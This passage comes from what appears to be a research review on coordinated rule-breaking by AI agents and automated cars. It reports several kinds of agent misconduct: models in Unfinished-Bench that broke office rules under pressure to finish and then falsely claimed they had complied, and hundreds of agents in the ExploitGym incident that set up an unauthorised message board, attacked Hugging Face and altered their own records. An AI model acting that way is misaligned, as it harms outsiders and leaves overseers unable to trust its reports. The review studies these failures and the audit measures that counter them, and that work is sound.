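Giving each agent its own threshold makes a population more lifelike but would make joint action harder. A legitimacy score of 60, for a situation that is serious but unclear, would clear the thresholds of six of the ten agents. If two of the ten, picked at random, were driving the cars in the narrow street, the score would clear both thresholds one time in three and only one threshold more than half the time. With only one cleared, that car might mount the kerb alone, disturbing the people on the pavement and leaving the ambulance stuck. Connected cars could avoid this by comparing verdicts before either moved, but PAVE has no step for that.

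The legitimacy score also excludes what other agents are doing, by design, so that peer pressure doesn't count as a justification. But this would also exclude a partner's promise to move, and without that promise neither car has a good reason to mount the kerb. A designer who wanted PAVE agents to cooperate would have to count "the other car will move if I do" as a reason while still excluding "everyone else is doing it". Both are facts about other agents, and a model under pressure may not distinguish them.

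### Office agents under pressure to finish

The agents in the simulated town were given their rules and examples. At work, an agent often has to find the rule in a document after the person who set the task has left for the day. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, in seven invented organisations with staff directories, internal documents and working software. It used 97 scenarios and 13,968 trials in all.

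In each task with a rule, the agent can fully achieve the goal only by doing something the rule forbids, such as making a payment that lacks a second signature or deleting mailboxes that lawyers have ordered the company to keep. The people who could give permission are away, and the agent cannot contact them. The user cannot waive the rule, whereas the passenger in Slavkovik and colleagues' robot taxi may accept liability for a U-turn.

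Lee and colleagues varied where the rule appeared and whether the agent was under pressure to finish. The rule was either in an internal document that the task referred to or in the user's instructions. To add pressure in half the trials with a rule, they instructed the agent not to leave the job undone, and the software sent it back to work whenever it stopped early, up to six times. Each reminder was labeled as automatic and not from the user.

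| Average share of runs in which the agent broke the rule | No pressure | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Same rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Agents broke rules more often under pressure, but where the rule appeared mattered much more. Agents under pressure broke the user's rules less often than agents under no pressure broke the organisation's. This puts people other than the user at greater risk, because the rules that protect them, such as a customer's refusal, another team's booking or a traffic law, are unlikely to be in the user's instructions. An operator could copy such rules into the instructions, but would first have to know which ones would apply to the task.

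About half of the extra violations under pressure came before the agent had received a single reminder, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them. Lee and colleagues also sent agents the automatic notice without any instruction to continue, which made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. The extra violations therefore seem to have come more from being told to finish than from getting another turn.

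#### Very different models

Almost none of the models were close to the averages. Without pressure, six of the models broke the documents' rules in 50 to 66 per cent of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5 to 6.2 per cent. Under pressure, rates ranged from 1 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 90 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

A model could score well by doing very little, so Lee and colleagues included versions of the tasks in which no rule forbade the action. GLM 5.3 took the action in 94 per cent of those. When a rule did forbid it, the model nearly always stopped, even when the software prompted it to go ahead. So at least one current model can tell a forbidden act from a permitted one in realistic office work.

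The tasks don't show whether GLM 5.3 would break a rule when it should. Stopping was the right answer in every task that had a rule, so a model that always obeyed rules would have scored perfectly, even if it might also wait at a red light while a café burned. PAVE's experiment covers both mistakes, breaking a rule without good reason and obeying one that should be broken, but it more or less supplies the answers in advance.

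#### Breaking a rule they had written down

The agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. When agents under pressure broke a document's rule, the rule had appeared in their results before they first used the tools for the job in 98.3 per cent of cases. Lee and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a sample of transcripts, and in 87 of 98 such violations the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

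The same reader classified the reasons that agents gave in 178 violations under pressure. An agent could give several:

| Reason for going ahead | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| The user's goal | 83% |
| The instruction to finish | 42% |
| A reminder | 37% |
| An exception applies | 30% |
| The tool allows it | 23% |
| The approver is away | 20% |
| The harm will be small | 19% |

Few of these reasons would pass a legitimacy check. Every violation in these tasks served the user's goal, so citing that goal does not help tell a good violation from a bad one. An absent approver is a reason to wait. Of the agents that stopped when they were not under pressure, 88 per cent cited the rule or the missing approval.

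The claim that an exception applied matters because granted exceptions depend on agents reading them correctly. Many of the tools had an emergency option for when the normal procedure was blocked, and a document listed the conditions under which staff could use it. Those conditions were never met in these tasks, but agents used the option in 63 of the 178 violations, usually after trying the normal procedure and finding it blocked.

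An agent running on Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that had only one of its two required signatures. It had access to an emergency option, but that option was only for resending payments the bank had returned. At first, the agent stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second reminder, it noted what the option was for, used it anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the rule directly, the same model didn't use the option, even after six reminders.

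The tools required a reason before they allowed an emergency option. This evidently did not help much, since language models are good at supplying reasons. A payment system could instead check directly whether the bank had returned the payment. Most of the conditions on the Bavarian truck trial could likewise be checked without relying on a justification from the control system, such as whether a truck was going faster than 80 km/h or approaching an interchange.

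#### What the agents reported afterwards

Lee and colleagues also looked at the agent's final report for each of the 178 violations. In 60 reports, the agent falsely said it had complied. In 49, it described what it had done without calling it a violation, and in 2 it left the violation out. The agent disclosed the violation in the other 67 and also defended it in 43 of those.

These cases all come from tasks that the model had handled properly without pressure, and the number from each model was capped, so the proportions would not hold for violations in general. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. On the whole, the models that broke rules most often were also the least likely to report it. A manager who relied on the agents' own reports would therefore get the most reassuring ones from some of the agents that broke rules most often.

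The tests did not include closed models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and each agent worked alone. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved a closed model and a very large group of agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared system, and hundreds then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

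METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined.

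As in Unfinished-Bench, many of the agents could not properly complete their task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any of its models. The agents had found a shortcut to the secret strings within hours, but they believed that an automatic grader would reject answers obtained that way. Most of the agents that joined at the peak of the attack hoped to find out how the grader worked.

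OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The shortcut would have earned full marks, so the attack gained the agents nothing even by their own standard. *B* was zero in the inequality for judging a deviation by its outcome, though the agents thought otherwise. Hundreds of them shared information for days without correcting the mistake.

#### Knowing and joining anyway

Agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of recognition, so we don't know whether all 700 agents recognized that they were exceeding their task. Still, METR found it often enough to conclude that agents knew the attack was out of scope and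 that ethical doubts very rarely held them back.

PAVE's instructions explicitly rule out "peers doing it" as an excuse. The excuse had more force here than it would for two strangers jaywalking, because the peers were offering help and asking for some in return. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. In a way, they were good at the part of Regan's theory that people find hard: finding willing partners and trusting them. But Regan's cooperators aim at the best result for everyone, and these agents mostly considered one another's interests.

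One exception was an agent that decided the activity on the board was malicious and stayed out of it. Another held back from using a credential that could have shut down some of Hugging Face's machines, but kept using other access it should not have had. METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none of them tried.

Most agents in ordinary use would presumably be less willing than the 90 per cent figure suggests. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 533 were ones that had already found an unauthorised message board and stayed on it. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that was unusually persistent, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. The figure is also uncertain because METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5 per cent of the agents ran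 on, and because some agents had altered records of what they did.

The incident also differs from the case of two trucks on a motorway. OpenAI wrote these limits for AI agents, and one of them banned communication, so nobody could argue that it assumed slow human beings who cannot share their plans. The attack also harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, so it was not a harmless departure from an outdated rule. The same agents might behave differently if a rule no longer protected anyone. The incident is still relevant because it shows how the agents reasoned as a group, most clearly in the rules they made for themselves.

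#### Holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents were working on the same systems and kept getting in each other's way. They began to post a "hold" when they wanted others to wait and a "veto" when they objected to a plan, and they named owners for shared pieces of work. These conventions were often sensible. In one case, a shared file had disappeared and its owner was not answering. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

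Other agents treated the conventions as a formality. One announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, and it went ahead.

The group also stopped one action on ethical grounds. An agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the second agent had found the stolen credentials that helped start the attack.

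The clearest example of how these rules affected the agents' judgement is an agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service. In METR's paraphrase, it observed that there were no holds and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It then seems to have concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to, though METR is unsure exactly what this last step meant. The agent looked to the board for permission when it needed the owner's, and the paraphrase does not mention whether the owner had agreed.

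OpenAI describes something similar during the attack itself. When an agent with access to Hugging Face's servers asked the others to hold while it prepared its next step, they did so and talked of waiting for its "GO". One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then returned to the goal. Another agent paused because it did not want to do unauthorised harm to real systems, and a peer posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

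By 13 July some agents were signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had issued a hold or a go-ahead. Signatures are a sound way to prevent impersonation, but they don't prove that an agent had the right to give an order.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's terms, the agents had invented social laws. The holds and vetoes kept them from colliding with each other, much as keeping to the right does for robots in a corridor. Nobody outside the group, including Hugging Face, could post a veto. An agent could follow all these rules and still seriously harm an outsider, while its record of consultation made the act look properly authorised.

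#### Whether a second opinion helps

Agents in a group can catch each other's mistakes, but how much this helps depends on how independent their judgments are. Suppose each agent wrongly approves one bad plan in ten. Three agents that judge separately and make unrelated mistakes will all approve only one bad plan in a thousand. If they are copies of one model reading the same message, they may well make the same mistake, and all three could approve nearly one bad plan in ten, so their agreement would be hardly better evidence than a single approval.

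The agents on the message board were close to that second situation. Nearly all ran on the same model, they had similar tasks, and each could see that the others had already joined. It would be better for each agent to record its verdict before seeing the others', and for at least one agent to run on a different model and have no stake in the plan. For instance, GLM 5.3 and gpt-oss-120b would have disagreed about most of the Unfinished-Bench tasks that had the rule in an internal document.

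An agent's disagreement protects outsiders only if it can stop the plan. In the narrow street, the ambulance cannot pass unless both cars move, so if the plan fails either car's legitimacy check, both stay on the road. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on any particular agent. One agent looked at what the others were doing and refused to take part, but about 700 went ahead without it.

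## Whether outsiders can check a coordinated deviation afterwards

People outside a plan usually find out about it only after the agents have acted, if at all. To judge it, they need an *audit record*, stored evidence from which they can reconstruct what the agents did, which agents did it and why. A car that breaks a rule alone can store most of that evidence itself. When two cars break a rule together, whether the act was safe may depend on their agreement, which may be missing from both cars' logs.

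### Two cars on a red light

Suppose two automated cars from different manufacturers approach a junction late at night, one from the south and one from the west, both at 40 km/h. The lights are red in both directions because someone has pressed the button at the pedestrian crossing. The cars detect nobody and make a reservation between themselves, without an intersection manager. The southern car will have the patch of road where their paths cross from 10.0 to 10.8 seconds after they first make contact, and the western car will have it from 11.3 to 12.1. Both keep to the plan and drive on.

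An investigator with only the western car's sensor data would see what looks like a near miss. When the southern car left the shared patch, the western car was less than 6 metres from it and had not braked. The reservation explains why the western car had not braked, but a log of speeds and distances might not include the reservation.

The missing agreement can also hide a fault. Suppose a parked van blocks both cars' view of the far crossing. The southern car reports that it has detected no pedestrians. The western car takes this to mean that the crossing is empty and replies that the junction is clear, which the southern car treats as confirmation. Either log alone would show that a car consulted the other before it moved. Only someone who compared the two logs would notice that neither car had seen the crossing.

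Comparing the logs takes care because the plan leaves only half a second between the cars. If the western car's clock runs 0.6 seconds slow, the logs will show both cars in the same place at once. An error in the other direction could hide a real overlap.

To judge the crossing, an investigator would need to know:

- which rule the cars broke, and any exception they relied on
- what messages they exchanged, with times from a common clock
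- the identity of each agent, including its manufacturer and software version
- the risk each car estimated before it moved, and whose risk it counted
- which alternatives the cars rejected, such as waiting for green
- who had the authority to allow the crossing, and whether they did

If an intersection manager had granted the reservation, its operator could have kept a copy, and the investigator would not have to rely on the cars. When the cars make a plan privately, no one else has a copy unless someone requires it.

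### What vehicles have to store

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules require a driverless car to have a recorder that stores its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be in a read-only format, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years.

The recorder rule is useful after a crash, but the two cars at the junction did not crash, so it would not require either of them to keep anything. Even after a crash, sensor data need not include the messages between the cars. A thirty-second recording would be long enough to cover the exchange at the junction, but not an agreement on spacing that a platoon had made an hour earlier.

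*Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (Scottish Law Commission, 2022) covers proposals for a specialist unit to investigate incidents and for keeping data from a *data storage system for automated driving* for three years. Such a system mainly logs when the automation was on and when it asked a person to take over. These records help establish whether a person or the software was driving, which is already known when neither car has a driver.

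AI agents have sometimes falsified parts of their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, and many agents in Unfinished-Bench failed to disclose their violations. Investigators therefore need logs that the agents cannot alter. Logs held by the company that runs the agents may not be safe either. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and the robotaxi stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

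### Rules that software can check

A fleet of cars produces far more data than people can read. Researchers have therefore translated traffic rules into formal logic, so that software can search the data for breaches. *ROMAN* (2026), a paper on testing automated driving systems, gives an example from Chinese law, which lets a driver turn right on red if this does not impede other vehicles or pedestrians. In simplified form, the translation is

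$$\text{red light}\wedge\text{turning right}\wedge\text{nobody with priority ahead}\wedge\text{junction ahead}\ \Rightarrow\ F_{[0,T]}(\text{speed}>v_0)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and *F* means "at some point within the next *T*". So if all the conditions on the left hold, the car must exceed a minimum speed *v*₀ within that time.

However, the formula requires the turn, which the law only permits. A cautious car that waited for green would therefore violate the formula without breaking the law. This may not matter to engineers who want to find cars that get stuck, but treating that car as a violator would be a serious mistake in an investigation that assigned blame.

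The rule that the two cars broke, that a car facing a red light must not cross the line, is easier to write as a formula. Software could find both breaches from the cars' positions and the state of the light, without reading any messages. If the law allowed cars to cross on red with a valid reservation, the formula would need a term for that, and the software would need a trustworthy list of reservations to check.

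Writing such formulas by hand is slow, and they need updating whenever the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to work out which of 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law apply to which road situations. On average, their method found about 95 per cent of the matches identified by human annotators, but about a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. They used a small model, so a stronger one might do better. In an audit, a wrong match could lead the auditor to report a violation of a law that did not apply to the car.

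A correct formula can still give the wrong result if it accounts for only one car's possible manoeuvres. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether a car is about to come within two seconds of a collision. The software considers different manoeuvres for that car but assumes that every surrounding car keeps its current acceleration. If an oncoming car has promised to start braking in one second, the promise doesn't affect the result, so the software could report a danger that the braking would prevent. It could also miss a danger created by the other car's agreement to speed up.

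### Checking a rule and checking an outcome

An auditor enforcing a rule checks whether the light was red when the car crossed the line. Judging the outcome instead means comparing crossing with what would have happened if the cars had waited, which nobody can observe.

Part of that comparison is easy, since the traffic light's timing data might show that the cars would have waited another 20 seconds. The risk is much harder to judge, because a crossing that ended well may still have been too dangerous. If a plan has a one in a hundred chance of hitting someone, about 99 out of 100 crossings will end with nobody hurt. An investigator would need about 3,000 crossings without a collision to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one was below one in a thousand.

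Logged risk estimates would help if the cars stored them before they moved. Suppose a manufacturer's cars made 50,000 such crossings and put the risk at one in a thousand each time. If the estimates were right, about 50 crossings would have gone wrong. If 200 did, the cars were badly underestimating the risk, though an investigator couldn't have seen this from any single log. The investigator would also have to count the people who jumped back onto the kerb, and the cars may not have recorded those cases as a problem.

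Software can also replay a scene with a different decision. In one of Labzhaniia and colleagues' examples, a car moving at 5 metres per second must choose between two lanes. The car ahead in the left lane is moving at the same speed, and the one in the right lane at only 2 metres per second. The software finds that choosing the left lane is safe and choosing the right lane breaks the two-second rule. An investigator could use this method to examine the alternatives that two cars rejected, but the results would depend on the software's assumptions about how everyone else would behave.

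California's regulation uses both kinds of test. A manufacturer must certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety of" its passengers or other road users. An investigator can first check whether the light was red, but must also consider what else the cars could have done if the manufacturer relies on the exception. The exception would not cover two cars that crossed only to save 20 seconds.

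This is a considerable advantage for agents that keep to the rule or use an exception whose conditions outsiders can measure. An agent that judges by outcomes could still be right to cross, but outsiders would have to trust an estimate that they usually cannot check from one case.

### Breaches that nobody records

Defenders of automated vehicles can reply with Reed and colleagues' point that most human breaches, which are common, go unseen. *SinD 2.0* (2026) used drone footage and found that motor vehicles ran red lights at a rate of 18 per cent at one junction in Chongqing. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applied formal rules to recordings of ordinary traffic and found that drivers in Germany were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 per cent of the time. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports that just over half of the drivers in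 a large dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo kept strictly to a safe distance, and most of the others nearly did.

Waymo's cars in New York allowed an unplanned comparison of automated and human driving. Their permits to test automated driving expired on April 1, 2026, and people took over the driving. By late July, the city's cameras had ticketed one car for speeding nine times in about five weeks, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026), which also noted that the cars did not drive recklessly when they drove themselves.

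But the cameras belonged to the city. Outsiders can't check a machine's breaches if the manufacturer keeps the data, even though the machine may record them more fully than any camera could. Breaches that outsiders can see are easier to check. A parking officer needs only to look at the car and the sign. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025, up from 589 the year before, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The service grew rapidly over the same period, so the increase does not show that the cars parked worse. Someone who saw two cars cross on red could report the breach just as easily, but would know nothing about the plan behind it.

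Connected cars could therefore be much easier to check than human drivers, as long as someone other than the manufacturer can access the evidence.

### A record that several parties hold

If cars from two rival firms break a rule together, letting one firm keep the only record would be unfair to the other. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested CoordX, an alternative they had helped design. Each agent cryptographically signs its actions, every party holds a copy of the record, and a fixed rule determines which actions are valid.

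Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran four studies, with 79 runs in all, in a simulated town of ten agents that all ran on the same Grok model. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They chose Grok because its agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. The agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings.

Signing actions made no clear difference to the number of crimes on its own. Towns with signed actions averaged 8.7 crimes and towns without them averaged 12.3, but there were only three runs of each and the results varied widely. Nobody used the signatures to stop or punish anything. When the system also blocked the four criminal actions, there were no crimes.

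Another study allowed the crimes but let victims and witnesses report them. The signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent when proof depended on witnesses. The researchers had set the chance of proof without the record to match how often police in New South Wales take legal action, so the gap partly reflects that assumption. Proof did little to change the behaviour of the main offender, an agent instructed in its profile to create conflict, which committed 86 per cent of the crimes. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within an hour of game time.

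The last study is the most relevant to cars from different firms. It divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the platform, kept the only log and judged every complaint. In others, each organisation checked the actions itself, and no organisation could approve its own agents' actions. The researchers then made one organisation cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the others.

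| | Crimes | False reports that led to a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest central host** | 0 | None filed |
| **Cheating central host** | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| **Shared record, honest organisations** | 0 | None filed |
| **Shared record, one organisation cheating** | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints about crimes. An honest host worked as well as the shared record, but the other organisations could not tell which kind of host they had.

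Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that these results follow largely from the design. The agents could not attack CoordX itself, and only one organisation cheated at a time. Firms whose cars had broken a rule together might want to cheat together, which is a harder case. The agents could still use permitted messages to mislead one another or agree to act against a third agent, and the researchers did not measure this. So a shared record for the cars at the junction would have preserved the message that the junction was clear, but would not have shown that the message was wrong.

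A shared record also reduces privacy, since every party receives a copy of every entry. Two car makers might not want to tell each other where their passengers go. They could give an independent body the full record and keep only proof that nobody had changed it.

Investigators must also be able to connect a signature to a responsible party. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for shared infrastructure outside any one agent, including systems for identifying agents, reporting incidents and reversing agents' actions. They also cite a draft internet standard that would give agents short-lived permission to make particular requests of each other. Together, these could help establish which agent acted and what it was permitted to do, although an identifier for the car alone wouldn't show which version of the software was driving it.

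### Who answers for the breach

A driverless car has no driver to fine, so since July 1, 2026, California police officers who see one break a traffic law have been able to issue a *notice of noncompliance* to its manufacturer. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, state officials say this closes a long-standing enforcement gap.

The notice must confirm that the automated system was on and give the alleged violation, date, time, place and the car's licence plate. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit. But the notice carries no set penalty. According to the California State Assembly's background paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do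 with a notice, or how police could make sure that the manufacturer has passed it on.

The DMV can now also limit the size of a company's fleet and where and how fast its cars may drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In November 2026, it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such restrictions give a company a far better reason to fix its software than a notice without a fine.

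For the two cars at the junction, an officer would have to send separate notices to two manufacturers. Neither notice would have to mention the other car or any messages between the cars. The DMV could connect the two notices by time and place, and could demand more technical information from both companies, perhaps including the messages. But someone would first have to suspect that the cars had acted together. When manufacturers report a stranded car, the DMV already requires them to say whether several of their own cars got stuck at once. It could add a similar question to the notice that also covers other companies' cars.

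If the crossing injured someone, the two firms would also have to settle who pays. California requires each manufacturer to show that it can pay judgments for collisions its own vehicles cause, but this rule doesn't determine how two firms share the cost. Under the state's general negligence law, each party at fault is liable for all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of other harm, such as pain.

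Suppose a pedestrian has economic losses of $600,000 and other harm worth $400,000, and a court puts 70 per cent of the fault on the southern car's maker and 30 per cent on the western car's. The pedestrian could collect $720,000 from the western car's maker, which is all of the economic losses plus 30 per cent of the other harm. That firm could then try to recover $420,000 from the southern car's maker. In Britain, the insurer of an automated vehicle that causes an accident normally pays the victim first and then claims against whoever was responsible, so the victim does not have to work out which car misled the other.

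American courts sometimes go further and hold everyone who took part in a wrongful plan responsible for all the harm. It is unclear whether they would treat a brief exchange between two cars as such a plan. If they did, a company could be liable for a mistake by another company's software, so it would have a strong reason to be careful about which cars its own cars made plans with.

Without that doctrine, the division of fault depends heavily on the messages. The southern car's maker would argue that its car relied on being told the junction was clear, and the western car's maker would argue that its car only repeated what it had heard. If the messages are missing, a court may be unable to choose between them. If the court split the cost equally in such cases, the firm more at fault would benefit from losing its log. A better rule would presume a firm at fault if it could not produce its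 car's messages.

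## How rule-breaking affects the trust of people outside the group

A pedestrian who sees two cars run a red light together does not see the messages the cars exchanged, though an investigator may eventually recover them. The next day, the pedestrian has to decide whether to step out when the light turns red for traffic.

### When it pays to rely on a red light

Suppose that stepping out at once saves the pedestrian a few seconds, worth 1, and that a collision costs 1,000. If *q* is the chance that an approaching car runs the light, relying on the light pays when

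$$(1-q)\times 1-q\times 1000>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } q<\frac{1}{1001}$$

If people valued their lives at only a thousand times a few seconds, cars would have to stop more than about 99.9 per cent of the time. Most people value their lives far more than that, so the real requirement is stricter.

Now suppose that one car in 500 crosses on red under a shared plan, always after checking that nobody is on the crossing. These cars never hit anyone. But the pedestrian sees cars running the light at twice the acceptable rate and cannot tell a car that checked from one that didn't, so the pedestrian is now better off waiting until the traffic has visibly stopped.

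The pedestrian might guess that some of those cars would have stopped for a person. If *s* is the share of them that would not have stopped, relying on the light is worthwhile when *qs* is below 1/1001. If one car in 500 runs the light (*q* = 1/500), *s* must be less than about a half. In this example *s* is zero, but the pedestrian cannot tell that from the kerb.

Pedestrians also could not learn quickly from experience whether it is safe to cross, because they would have to watch about 3,000 cars in a row stop, and hardly anyone keeps count. They rely on the light mainly because the law requires drivers to stop and they expect almost everyone to obey. Seeing a car run a red light as if stopping were optional undermines that expectation.

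The loss can easily exceed what the cars gain. Suppose that for every 500 cars that reach the light, one runs it and saves 20 seconds, and 100 people use the crossing. If each person now waits three seconds to check that the traffic has stopped, they lose 300 seconds in total. This loss is part of *C*, the burden on outsiders.

Manufacturers may also exceed the limit together without any of them noticing. If four manufacturers each account for one red-light crossing in every 2,500 cars at a junction, each is well below the limit of one in 1,001, but pedestrians face a combined rate of one in 625. Only someone who oversees all four could set a total that keeps the light reliable.

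The example has limits, because many pedestrians already look before they step out, and where drivers often run red lights, as at the junction in Chongqing, people have little trust to lose. In these cases, the harm falls mostly on people who cannot check for themselves, such as a blind person crossing by an audible signal.

Ambulances can drive through red lights without losing people's trust, because the siren shows which vehicle is making an exception. AI agents could also signal when they break a rule together, but the signal would work only if people knew what it meant. Few motorists, for example, know about the purple light on linked trucks.

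Agents that judge by outcomes might instead prefer to break rules when nobody is watching. That would protect trust for a while. But if someone published the logs, people would learn that the cars had been breaking the law and had deliberately done so when nobody would notice.

### How people interpret an unexpected movement

People near an automated car often guess its intentions from how it moves. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019), participants trusted cars least when they moved in ways designed to defy social expectations or discourage crossing. Some participants thought a car speeding up had failed to notice them. One reported trusting a car highly because it braked as soon as it "saw" them.

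A connected car that speeds up to keep a reserved slot at a junction would look much like the cars these participants distrusted. It may have detected the pedestrian and calculated that it has plenty of room, but its movement suggests the opposite. The participants rated the cars on a virtual street where nobody could get hurt, so the ratings are better evidence of how people interpret a car's movement than of what they would do on a real road.

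*Safety and experience of other drivers while interacting with automated vehicle platoons* (2021) reports a simulator study in which 16 drivers joined a motorway beside a platoon of automated cars. The drivers found merging mentally demanding, unsafe and uncomfortable, and commonly expected the platoon to adapt to them. The team running the English truck trial had considered opening gaps at junctions but decided that this would not work well enough, so a real platoon might not make room as expected when a driver is running out of slip road.

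### Whether people judge machines more harshly

In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues asked UK residents to read nine short stories and judge vehicles that crossed the road's centre line. In some stories, the vehicle swerved in an emergency, for instance to avoid a pedestrian who had stepped out. In others, it had more time to decide, as when it moved over for an ambulance or passed a cyclist.

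Some participants read that an automated system was driving, and others that a professional driver was. Both had "an impeccable safety record". The stories ended either with a collision that caused minor injuries or with a near miss. In the first experiment, with 129 people, the line was broken and crossing it was legal. In the second, with 152 people, it was a double solid line and crossing was illegal. Participants rated how much they blamed whoever was driving, from 0 to 10. These are the averages for the automated and human drivers together:

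| | Near miss | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal crossing** | 2.15 | 3.92 |
| **Illegal crossing** | 2.90 | 5.49 |

Participants blamed the automated system more than the human driver for the same illegal crossing, and trusted it less. When the crossing was legal, they blamed it more than the human driver only in emergencies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people take for granted that a driver needs to swerve in an emergency, so they judge how well the driver did it and expect more of a machine.

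The outcome affected blame more than the legality of the crossing did. For illegal crossings, blame was about 2.6 points higher after a collision than after a near miss. Crossing a solid line instead of a broken one raised blame by about 1.6 points when there was a collision and 0.75 when there was a near miss. The comparison between the two lines is rough, because different people judged each. The stories also mentioned what would have happened if the vehicle had stayed in lane, which probably increased the effect of the outcome. Even so, a company whose cars broke a rule when the plan was very likely to work could expect severe blame on the rare occasion when it failed.

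Every story in these two experiments in which the vehicle crossed the line involved at least a near miss, so the results don't show how people react when a crossing is uneventful, as most would be. The participants also knew why the vehicle had crossed, whereas an oncoming driver would not and might judge the crossing more severely.

Judges may share the public's attitude. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich presented accidents to 967 trial judges. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances, and considered the same injuries more serious when a self-driving vehicle caused them. This could matter a great deal for the proposal to let vehicles break a rule first and have courts decide afterwards whether safety justified it.

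Some research, by contrast, has found that people blame cars less than human drivers. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a survey of 420 people about cars that hit a pedestrian or a wall. Fifty-six per cent of respondents did not hold the automated vehicle responsible, while 42 per cent did not hold the human driver responsible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people who judged cars that share control with a driver blamed the driver more than the car.

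These findings may be more consistent than they appear. Someone can think that a machine cannot be responsible and still distrust it or blame the company that made it. Also, when a person and a car share control, there is a person in the car to blame, whereas when two driverless cars make a plan, nobody inside them took part in it.

People also sometimes expect a machine to do what they think a person should not. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) discusses research on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Participants blamed a human for diverting it but blamed a robot for failing to. If the same attitude extends to traffic, people may resent a car that blocks an ambulance by waiting at a red light, but they may feel very differently about one that breaks the law to save time.

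### Whether an explanation restores trust

Kox and colleagues also ran their own experiment on what happens after a machine puts someone at risk. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, took part in two simulated military patrols. The partner who led the way and warned of explosives was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the rest. On each patrol, an explosion went off a few metres ahead without warning, but it harmed no one.

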